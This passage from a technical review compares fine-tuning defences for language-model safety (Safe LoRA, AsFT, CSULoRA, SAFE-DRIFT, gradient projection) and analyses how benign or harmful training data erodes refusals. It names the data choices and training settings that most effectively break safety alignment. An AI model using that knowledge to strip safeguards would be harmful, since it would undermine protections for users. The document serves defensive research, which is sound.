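It's also unclear whether the constraint held. Entesari and Fazlyab don't report the share of safety examples that got worse by more than 0.1, which is the quantity the method is supposed to limit. They did vary α on the film-review task. If α controlled safety, a larger value should allow more harm:

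| Permitted share α | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31.3% |
| 5% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 30.0% |
| 20% | 31.4% |

The differences are no larger than sampling noise on 700 prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a safety limit that can be made 20 times looser with no visible effect isn't limiting harmful answers. The noise from batches of ten may hide the effect of α, or the loss on the safety examples may predict harm poorly.

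### The reference model can be unsafe

The constraint prevents a model from getting much worse than its reference, so the finished model's safety depends on the reference. For two of the three models, the alignment stage made the reference more harmful than the original model. The table gives each model's share of harmful answers before and after GSM8K training in which half the data was harmful. The last column gives results for training that started from a different reference, which Entesari and Fazlyab trained with a defence called Antibody.

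| Model | Before alignment | Ordinary reference → finished | Antibody reference → finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 34.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% → 54.8% | 22.4% → 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% → 79.4% | 42.6% → 54.3% |

The Llama model stayed close to its reference, as intended, but gave harmful answers to almost four in five prompts. A developer who measured only the change during fine-tuning would judge the fine-tuning successful.

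The Llama result also gives reason to doubt that the safety loss measures safety well. The ordinary alignment stage trained the model to give the answers in the safety dataset, and harm rose by 23 points. The constraint then protected the probability of those same answers. One possible explanation is that many of the "safe" answers were harmless replies to risky questions, not refusals, so training on them made the model less likely to refuse.

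Antibody produced much safer references, but the constraint didn't preserve all of the improvement. On GSM8K, harm rose by about 12 to 14 points when training started from the Antibody references, and by 1 point or less when it started from the ordinary ones. On film reviews, the 4B model finished with more harm when it started from the Antibody reference (37.8%) than from the ordinary one (34.0%).

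Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the loss on their safety examples doesn't capture all the extra safety that Antibody adds. They chose τ for the ordinary reference and suggest that a safer reference may need a tighter threshold. They also mention scoring the model's own answers during training instead of the probability of fixed ones. That would bring the constraint closer to actual harm but reintroduce the scorer bias that distorted the safety budget in GRPO.

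## Safe LoRA, AsFT and SAFE-DRIFT: limiting the directions in which the weights move

Chance-constrained fine-tuning and SafeGrad need safety examples throughout training. Another approach is to decide in advance which directions the weights may move in, using existing models or a fixed set of prompts. The simplest of these methods need no safety data.

### Safe LoRA: projecting the finished update

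Developers of open models often publish two versions: a base model, which only predicts text, and a chat model, which has also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, treat the difference between them as a record of safety training. For each weight matrix, they compute the alignment matrix

V = W_chat − W_base

They then fine-tune the chat model with ordinary LoRA and replace the resulting update ΔW with CΔW, where

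C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Replacing ΔW with CΔW keeps the part of ΔW that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and removes the rest. To preserve what the model has learned, Safe LoRA makes this replacement only in matrices where ΔW and CΔW point in clearly different directions, meaning that their cosine is below a threshold. The method needs both sets of weights, but no data and no further training.

The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 3.0%.

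| Training data | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| About 50,000 harmless Alpaca examples | 86.7% | 6.7% |

The model kept nearly all of what it had learned about summarizing. Its score for word overlap with the correct summaries was 34% before training, 50.7% after LoRA and 49.8% after Safe LoRA, which changed only seven of the 64 trained matrices. In Llama-3-8B, Safe LoRA had to change about 35% of the matrices, and the failure rate fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%.

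The formula for C has a problem, however. If V is square and has full rank, C is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The matrices in the Llama-2 test are square, and the difference between two fully trained models will usually have full rank. Hsu and colleagues normally use a faster formula instead:

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This isn't a projection. It multiplies the update by a different factor along each of V's principal directions, and for a square matrix the average factor equals the typical (root-mean-square) size of an entry in V. If safety training moved a typical weight by 0.001, the average factor is 0.001 and the formula almost deletes the update.

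This would explain the result for the 100 harmful examples, where Hsu and colleagues changed every matrix. The repaired model was nearly identical to the original in its refusals and its conversation score (6.34 and 6.31 out of 10). The same explanation would also fit Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, in which Safe LoRA kept harm near the reference level but the model learned no maths. In the summary test, deleting the update from the same seven matrices would show whether the directions in V matter or only the choice of matrices.

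### AsFT: a penalty during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the same idea during training. They minimize

task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

with C as in Safe LoRA's exact formula and λ = 1. The penalty discourages movement orthogonal to the alignment direction. An *AsFT* conference abstract calls this a Lagrangian relaxation of a constrained problem, but λ is fixed, so the method doesn't enforce any particular limit.

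The evidence for the penalty comes from moving the weights of three chat models in different directions until the models became unsafe. Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful data. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. Yang and colleagues call this a "narrow safety basin".

But the penalty covers every direction orthogonal to V, and most of those have nothing to do with harm. Moving backward along the alignment direction is also unsafe, because subtracting V from the chat model gives back the base model, which has had no safety training. This update lies entirely within the permitted subspace, so the exact formula doesn't change it and AsFT doesn't penalize it.

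The penalty may also work mainly by keeping updates small. Yang and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.0006 between harmful updates and the alignment direction, so more than 99.9999% of such an update's squared length is orthogonal to it. If C keeps only that direction, the penalty is almost the same as λ‖ΔW‖², which discourages large updates in any direction. In their ablation, penalizing movement along the alignment direction left harm high, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the same would happen if the updates hardly moved in that direction.

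In tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks with 10% harmful data, AsFT cut the average rate of harmful answers from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised average task performance from 63.1% to 65.6%. When no base model is available, a variant of AsFT penalizes movement along directions learned from harmful data. On news classification, its average harm rate was 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for standard AsFT and 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

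### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of deleting

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full-rank problem by keeping only the strongest directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its squared size. It does this for both the input and output sides of the weight matrix, which gives two subspaces. These split a finished LoRA update into four blocks: one inside both subspaces, one inside only the input subspace, one inside only the output subspace, and one outside both.

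The method then looks for the update closest to the original, with a penalty λ_b on the squared size of each block b except the one inside both subspaces. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple answer. The unpenalized block stays as it is, and each of the others is multiplied by

1/(1 + λ_b), with λ_b = E_b/(E_in + 0.05E_total)

where E_b is the block's squared size, E_in that of the block inside both subspaces, and E_total that of the whole update.

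Suppose 20% of an update's squared size is inside both subspaces, 10% is in each mixed block and 60% is outside both. The mixed blocks then keep 71% of their length, and the outside block keeps 29%. An update that lies entirely outside both subspaces still keeps about 5%. Finally, the method finds the nearest matrix of the original LoRA rank.

The researchers trained two small models on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. Each cell shows accuracy on IFEval, then the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse.

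| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6%, 2.7% | 76.5%, 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0%, 60.6% | 84.4%, 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9%, 62.1% | 85.1%, 4.0% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2%, 1.7% | 85.8%, 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models, whereas Safe LoRA did so only on Gemma. On Llama, CSULoRA kept 60% of the gain in accuracy. However, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained with a single random seed and detected refusals by simple text matching, which can miss some. None of their comparison methods shrinks the whole update by the same factor, so it is unclear how much the choice of directions contributes.

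### From weight directions to changes in output

Comparing two models shows where training moved the weights, but not how a further change would affect the answers. Peng and colleagues measure that effect more directly. They run the chat model on harmful prompts that it refuses and collect the inputs X to a given layer. From these they compute a matrix Π that removes the directions the inputs use, so ΠX is close to zero. During fine-tuning, they replace each update ΔW with ΔWΠ. This changes the layer's output on those prompts by ΔWΠX, which is also close to zero, while the update can still improve answers to other prompts.

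*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) allows limited change instead of trying to prevent all change. The developer supplies a small set of target examples, a large pool of possible training examples, and reference prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. SAFE-DRIFT then chooses examples from the pool that should help with the target while changing the answers to the reference prompts as little as possible.

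It measures that change with Fisher information. Let s = ∇log p(y|x) be the list of rates at which the log-probability of an answer y rises as each weight rises. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[ssᵀ]

averaged over the reference prompts and the answers that the original model gives to them. If a weight has no effect on these answers, its row and column in F are zero.

### Why drift is approximately quadratic

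Let Δ be the change in the weights, p₀ the original model's probabilities and p the new model's. The drift is the KL divergence

D(Δ) = E[log p₀(y|x) − log p(y|x)]

This version averages over the original model's answers, not the new model's, but the two versions agree closely for small changes.

At Δ = 0, the drift and its gradient are both zero, as they are for SafeGrad's KL loss at the start of training. The second derivative is −E[∇²log p]. By the rules of differentiation, ∇²log p = ∇²p/p − ssᵀ. The average of ∇²p/p is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, and this leaves E[ssᵀ] = F. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

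D(Δ) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

If a model's only weight is the log-odds of refusing a request, and its refusal probability is 90%, then F is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Raising the weight by 0.1 gives a predicted drift of 0.00045 and an exact drift of 0.00044. Raising it by 1 gives a predicted drift of 0.045 and an exact drift of 0.035, so the approximation is less accurate for larger steps.

### The damped natural-gradient update

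If g is the gradient of the target loss, the best small update solves

maximize −g · Δ subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

where ρ is the drift budget and ε limits the length of the step. CPO's trust region has the same quadratic form, but it limits change on the task that the policy is learning, whereas this one limits change on prompts outside the task.

With multipliers σ for the drift limit and μ for the length limit, the derivative of the Lagrangian is zero when

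g + σFΔ + 2μΔ = 0

If both limits are active, solving for Δ gives

Δ = −(1/σ)(F + αI)⁻¹g, with α = 2μ/σ

This is a damped natural-gradient update. It moves less along directions that strongly affect the reference answers, and α controls how much less. As α grows, the direction approaches that of ordinary gradient descent. If only the length limit is active, the update is ordinary gradient descent.

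Jung and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the Fisher matrix has 25 and 1 on its diagonal, so moving along the first axis causes 25 times as much drift as moving the same distance along the second. If the target improves equally fast along both axes, with −g = (1,1), and ε is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, then both limits are active and α is about 5.3.

| Update | Δ | Target gain | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
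| Gradient step of full length | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.141 | 0.065 |
| Gradient step shortened to fit the budget | (0.028, 0.028) | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Damped natural-gradient step | (0.020, 0.098) | 0.118 | 0.010 |

Changing the direction keeps 84% of the gain with less than a sixth of the drift. The same limits keep less of the gain if most of the target's improvement lies along the sensitive axis, and only 45% when −g is at 15 degrees to that axis. Jung and colleagues call this overlap entanglement.

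SAFE-DRIFT uses this ideal update only to choose training examples. It compresses all the gradients to between 80 and 640 numbers each, then adds examples one at a time so that their combined gradient comes close to the update. The developer then fine-tunes normally on the chosen examples. The drift budget therefore applies to the calculated update, and the researchers state that it gives no guarantee for the fine-tuning that follows.

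### The limit on unwanted outputs

A drift limit also caps any rise in unwanted answers, even if nobody has labelled which answers are unwanted. For each prompt, let B be any set of bad answers. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on KL divergence, gives

average rise in the probability of B ≤ √(D/2)

For the calculated update, D is at most ρ plus Mε³/6, where M bounds the third derivatives that the quadratic approximation ignores.

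The square root makes this a weak guarantee. A drift of 0.01 allows a rise of 7 percentage points, so a model that gave harmful answers to 4% of the reference prompts could reach 11%. Keeping the rise below 1 point requires a drift of at most 0.0002. In one of the experiments below, ρ was 1, which would allow a rise of 71 points. The bound also covers only the kinds of prompts in the reference set.

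### Four tests without harmful requests

Jung and colleagues tested SAFE-DRIFT on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and compared it with four other ways of choosing data. The table shows the change after fine-tuning, with the range for the other methods in brackets. Figures are in percentage points, except for ESConv, which has its own scale.

| Target | Behaviour to preserve | Change on target | Change in preserved behaviour |
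|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | Stereotype score (StereoSet) | +13.2 (11.6 to 13.6) | +0.15 (0.54 to 1.16) |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +1.5 (2.1 to 3.9) | −3.8 (−8.3 to −6.2) |
| Emotional support (ESConv) | Maths (GSM8K) | +0.039 (0.037 to 0.053) | +8.4 (6.4 to 7.2) |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | +4.1 (−0.4 to 3.5) | +0.5 (−0.8 to 0.5) |

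SAFE-DRIFT preserved behaviour at least as well as the other methods in all four settings. The drawback was clearest on medical questions, where it learned the least of the five methods. This fits the theory, because 77% of the candidate examples there were entangled, meaning they helped with the target partly through directions that affect the reference answers. Stereotype scores varied so much between the three runs that SAFE-DRIFT's lead could be due to chance.

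The quadratic estimate was a useful guide to real drift. As the researchers varied the budget, the rank correlation between predicted and measured drift was 0.97 in the medical setting and 0.67 in the emotional-support setting. But when they repeated the programming test on five models, SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest predicted drift on all five and the lowest measured drift on only two. The researchers did not measure refusals or harmful answers in any of the four settings, so SAFE-DRIFT's safety benefit is still inferred from the theory.

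### A drift limit also blocks improvements

In the programming test, the base model already had some stereotype bias, and success meant leaving that bias unchanged, so even reducing it would have lowered a method's score.

KL divergence increases whether a model changes for the better or for the worse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and we measure only whether its answers are harmful or safe. Cutting the harmful rate to 1% produces about as much KL divergence as raising it to 33%. A limit tight enough to prevent the increase would also prevent the improvement.

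This happened in the emotional-support setting, where fine-tuning improved the preserved maths score and looser drift budgets tended to go with better reference results (a rank correlation of 0.74). In the medical setting, looser budgets went with worse reference results.

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA all shrink the update towards the chat model. If that model has a safety flaw, they can undo a repair along with the damage. A developer who wants to fix the flaw needs a one-sided measure, such as the loss on refusal examples, which can fall without using up a budget.

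### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA assume that V, the difference between the weights of a base model and its chat version, contains directions that matter specifically for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues, who object to defences based on subspaces, tested this assumption on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the chat models on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful examples, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. They then split each update into the part along V's strongest directions and the remainder, and measured GSM8K accuracy and harmfulness, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 5.

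If those directions were specific to safety, an update confined to them should do less harm than one confined to random directions. The opposite happened. Maths updates taught more maths when confined to V's strongest directions, and harmful updates did more harm. The table shows accuracy and harmfulness for the mixed data. (The paper's text discusses these figures as the result of removing directions, but they fit the caption, which describes keeping them.)

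| Model | Before training | Full update | Strongest half of V's directions | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |

Keeping V's strongest directions left all three models more harmful than keeping random ones. Removing the strongest directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but it reduced accuracy faster.

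They also compared the main directions of different updates. Maths training and harmful training overlapped the most. If safety had its own subspace, the largest overlap should have been between safety training and harmful training, because both change safety. When they replaced the chat model with one trained only to be safe, the largest overlap was between maths training and safety training. They repeated their weight tests layer by layer and found no layer that separated the two. They conclude that V's strongest directions are the ones where any training has a large effect.

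This is a serious problem for the reasoning behind Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA, which all treat movement within V's directions as safe. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace may partly reflect general learning, and they call CSULoRA a practical correction without a formal guarantee.

The best defense of these methods is that they only need to remove proportionately more harm than usefulness, which doesn't require a perfectly separate subspace. CSULoRA did this on both models. But shrinking an update may be enough to get the same effect. In the table above, even the random half kept a larger share of the accuracy gain than of the added harm on two of the three models. A comparison with uniform shrinking would show whether V adds anything.

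The finding affects Peng and colleagues' method differently. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce heavily overlapping internal activity, so blocking the directions that harmful prompts use may also block some useful learning. SAFE-DRIFT doesn't assume that the directions are separate. Where they overlap, it still limits the calculated drift, but the model learns less, as it did on medical questions.

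Supporters of a safety subspace could also argue that weight differences are the wrong way to identify it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) defines the sensitive directions as the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix, and Guo and colleagues compute that matrix on harmful prompts. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) also checks each direction by moving the model along it and measuring the effect on refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues' projection tests don't cover subspaces built this way. But the practical evidence for these subspaces is mixed. In Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' test on Llama-3.2-3B, the model trained with AlignGuard-LoRA failed to refuse 71.5% of harmful requests, a higher rate than after ordinary LoRA.

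The evidence for a separate subspace is stronger for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small subspace from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of such behaviour to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But removing the same small subspace from the weight gradients changed nothing. So a subspace whose removal from the activity changes behaviour may not help in deciding which directions the weights should be allowed to move in.

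## How safety is lost over many small steps

A first-order test uses g_c, the gradient of the safety cost at the current weights, to check whether a step in direction d would raise that cost. If the starting model already minimizes the cost, g_c is zero, so g_c · d is zero for every d and even the most damaging direction passes.

At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient of the safety loss is often close to zero. It is always zero when the loss is the KL divergence from the starting model, as in SafeGrad, because the divergence is at its minimum there. It is also close to zero when the loss is measured on refusal examples that the developer has just trained the model on. The damage then depends on second-order effects. A step of length η in a unit direction d raises the safety loss by about ½η²dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix. If F is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another,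 a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second. The gradient is near zero in both directions, so a test based on it can't distinguish them.

### How training bends into sensitive directions

Suppose safety depends mainly on 1,000 directions in a model with 3 billion weights. A random update would have only about one three-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so training on an unrelated task ought to be safe. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that this is false comfort, because an update that avoids the sensitive directions at first can bend into them later. Their theory has three conditions:

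- A few directions account for nearly all of the safety damage that small weight changes can do.
- The task gradient at the start has almost no component in those directions.
- The curvature of the task loss turns later steps towards them.

To see how this works, treat training as continuous motion, with t equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights move at velocity −g, where g is the task gradient. As they move, g changes, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. Early in training, the total movement is therefore

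θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

The first term has no component in the sensitive directions if g has none, but the second term may have one. Displacement in the sensitive directions then grows as t². Damage grows as the square of that displacement, so it grows as t⁴:

damage ≈ (γ²/8)t⁴

Here γ is the length of the sensitive part of Hg, with each direction weighted by the square root of its Fisher value. Early in training, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen.

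A new example with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Let the task loss be f = −x − xy and the safety cost be c = 50y², with training starting at (0,0). The task gradient there is (−1,0), so training first increases x, which leaves c unchanged. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the task loss, which raises c.

| Training time t | x | y | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
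| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

If the starting gradient has even a small sensitive component, damage grows as t² at first, and the t⁴ term dominates later. Damage here means KL divergence, so the share of harmful answers can follow a different curve. If the divergence grows as t⁴, Pinsker's inequality implies that this share rises at most in proportion to t².

### What the t⁴ law assumes

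Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model is already perfect on the relevant safety behavior, so any change counts as damage. They also assume exact gradients and continuous motion, whereas developers train with minibatches and usually with Adam. The result applies only to "sufficiently small" t, and they don't estimate how small t must be for a real model.

They call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but only under the three conditions, and the third already assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary fine-tuning meets the third condition.

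The proof also has a gap. It replaces the safety cost with a quadratic approximation, whose error can be as large as the cube of the total movement. Total movement grows as t, so the error can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The lower bound on damage can therefore be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee that any damage occurs.

A small change to the example shows that this matters. If the safety loss is 50(y − x²/2)², it starts with the same Fisher matrix and zero gradient as before, so all three conditions still hold. But the safe weights now lie on a curve that the training path follows almost exactly. At t = 0.4 the loss is only about 0.0005 instead of 0.33, and it grows roughly as t⁸. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues let the sensitive directions rotate during training and add the condition that the bending must outweigh the rotation. The t⁴ law needs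 a condition of this kind from the start.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix of each part of two small models from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the small sample accounts for part of this pattern.

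They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and had another model grade answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows average grades for five of the datasets.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
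| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples with gradients like those of harmful data | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The researchers calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each finished model, where Δ is the total change in the weights. When they trained all the weights, bad advice and harmful answers generally produced more overlap than ordinary data. The specially selected Alpaca examples were an exception, because training on them did a lot of harm but their overlap wasn't clearly different from that of harmless data. Maths training also fits the theory poorly, because it made Qwen3-1.7B nearly as harmful as bad medical advice did, yet its overlap was low. With LoRA, the score wasn't clearly related to harm.

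A developer can calculate the score only after training, because it uses the weights of the finished model, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to predict danger from the training data before deployment. Their experiments also didn't measure γ or follow damage over time, so they tested neither the bending nor the t⁴ curve.

### Do existing defences protect only the first step?

Springer and colleagues argue that first-order defences address "only the initial snapshot" of a process that keeps changing. Some methods fit this description. *GradShield* (2026) filters training data by checking whether each example's gradient would lower the starting model's safety score, which it estimates from a single safety example. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a projection based on the original model's internal activity to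 protect general ability during safety training. Safe LoRA and AsFT also fix their directions in advance.

The theorem is about training with no constraint, so it doesn't show that a fixed projection fails. If a method removes the same sensitive directions from every step, the weights never move along them, however much the task loss curves. A fixed projection fails only if the sensitive directions change. The table shows how much safety is lost at t = 0.4 in both versions of the example, in the limit of very small steps.

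| Method | Cost 50y² | Cost 50(y − x²/2)² |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.33 | 0.0005 |
| Remove y from every step | 0 | 0.32 |
| Recompute the sensitive direction at every step | 0 | 0 |

In the second version, the fixed projection does far more damage than no constraint, because it stops the model from following the safe curve.

The criticism that safety directions are computed only once also doesn't apply to SafeGrad, which recomputes its safety gradient at every step, or to OGPSA, which updates its directions every few steps. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this exception when they write that the drift is inevitable "unless projections are continuously updated".

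These methods can still react late, because the safety gradient is hard to detect until the model has drifted. Suppose the model has moved a distance y along a direction with Fisher value λ, so the safety gradient has length λy. If minibatch noise has size s, the gradient exceeds the noise only once y reaches about s/λ. By then the safety loss has risen by about s²/(2λ), which is 0.005 if λ is 100 and s is 1. Larger safety batches shorten the delay by reducing the noise.

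The evidence so far suggests that recomputing works fairly well. Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad over about 1,000 steps on data that was 25% harmful, and harm stayed low, while it rose steadily under two other defences. But that data conflicted with safety from the start, so a first-order test could detect the problem immediately.

Harmless data is a better test of the theory. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The model failed to refuse 16.0% of 520 harmful requests after ordinary training, but only 0.6% with A-GEM, an older method that removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with a batch of safety examples. A-GEM has no extra safety term, so recomputed projection alone was enough on this test. However, the model became less useful, with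 its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, falling from 4.46 to 3.81.

Researchers could settle the question by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same harmless data in three ways: without a constraint, with a projection fixed at the start, and with a projection recomputed at every step. They would compare the runs at equal task performance, measuring harmful answers and movement along the sensitive directions over thousands of steps. If only the recomputed projection kept the model safe, updating the directions would be enough. If it also failed, even with large safety batches, developers would need methods that account for curvature directly.

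A developer could also measure the bending in the same experiment. Springer and colleagues say that computing the second derivatives takes too much compute for large models, but calculating γ requires only the product Hg. A developer can approximate Hg by moving the weights slightly along g, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the distance moved.

### Safety lost in 25 steps

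Guo and colleagues showed how quickly harmless data can undo refusals. They made two safer versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one by training on 256 harmful prompts paired with refusals and the other on about 10,000. These versions gave no harmful answers on the test. Guo and colleagues then trained all the weights on ordinary Alpaca examples. Training on 100 examples took only about 25 steps.

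| Model | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, 256 refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen, standard | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, 256 refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

A perfect safety score before fine-tuning gave little protection. The versions with 256 extra refusals finished less safe than the standard models. A Llama model made safe with DPO went from 0% to 67.0% unsafe responses after 100 examples.

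Most of the damage happened within the first 25 steps, and 5,000 examples added little or no further damage. These results therefore can't confirm or refute the t⁴ law, which describes only the beginning of the rise.

### Gradient conflict contributes but isn't necessary

Harmless examples can make a model less safe even when they cause little gradient conflict. Fine-tuning the Llama version with 256 extra refusals on the 100 low-conflict Alpaca examples described earlier raised its share of harmful answers from zero to 54.2%. Random examples raised it to 83.0%, so avoiding conflict clearly helped in this case.

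However, Guo and colleagues ranked the examples by their gradients at the start of training. An example with low conflict at that point could still conflict ten steps later, as the bending theory predicts. The experiment therefore shows that safety can collapse without strong initial conflict. Showing that it can collapse without any conflict would require measuring the gradients throughout training.

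Their own explanation is that the model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer refuses them as a result. They call this a routing failure and place it in the last layers. The 11.2-fold rise in sharpness described earlier occurred in the final layer, after safety training had made the safety loss about 100 times flatter in most layers.

They also translated each layer's internal activity into the words it made more likely. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew in the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger. This supports the idea that fine-tuning overrode the refusal signal without erasing it.

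Another test is only weak evidence of where in the network the damage began. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first word of the answer, and this restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the only step after that layer is the conversion into word probabilities, so copying its activity is almost the same as copying the output. The result should be near 100% wherever the damage began.

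Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.8% for the version with 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000. The model can't learn anything about safety from a fixed opening, so it must have kept much of its ability to refuse.

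The repair had little effect on most tests of general ability, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 11 to 13 points in the models with 10,000 refusals when all the weights had been trained. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests, so some of the recovery may be a greater tendency to refuse any request.

### Training settings

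The training in Guo and colleagues' study also did unusually large damage to the model's general knowledge. After 100 Alpaca examples, the standard Llama model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 it was 28.0%, barely better than guessing among four answers. A developer who saw such a large loss would probably change the settings before worrying about gradient conflict. With LoRA, accuracy was still 68.2% after 100 examples, and the model hadn't become less safe.

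*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) gives more reason to suspect the training settings. It used harmless examples chosen for their effect on safety. Harm rose when the learning rate went above 0.00005, and was highest with 50 to 100 examples and batches of 10 to 20. Guo and colleagues' settings were close to the most harmful on all three measures, with a learning rate of 0.00005, 100 examples and batches of 20.

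Kim and colleagues tested how much a developer can gain by changing only the training settings. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data and number of batches combined into each step. On Dolly, the best combination cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't refuse from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the share fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, and the MT-Bench score fell slightly.

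Part of the explanation is probably that the model's weights move less. With 14,400 examples, one pass in batches of 16 takes 900 steps, while five passes in batches of 256 take about 280. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to be more harmful. If the t⁴ law held, halving the learning rate for the same number of steps would cut early damage to a sixteenth. Doubling the number of steps to compensate would cancel this benefit, apart from any gain from smaller and less noisy steps.

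The improvement is less impressive on harder tests. This table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar.

| Method | Harmful requests, plain | Harmful requests, disguised | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Better settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
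| A-GEM | 0.6% | 43.9% | 67.6% |
| Weight averaging | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |

With better settings, almost half of the disguised attacks still succeeded, and the model handled harmless requests less well. Results also varied between models. On plain requests, the rate fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. Both models improved greatly but were still far from safe.

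### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging had the best balance in that table. Kim and colleagues keep a running average of the model's weights:

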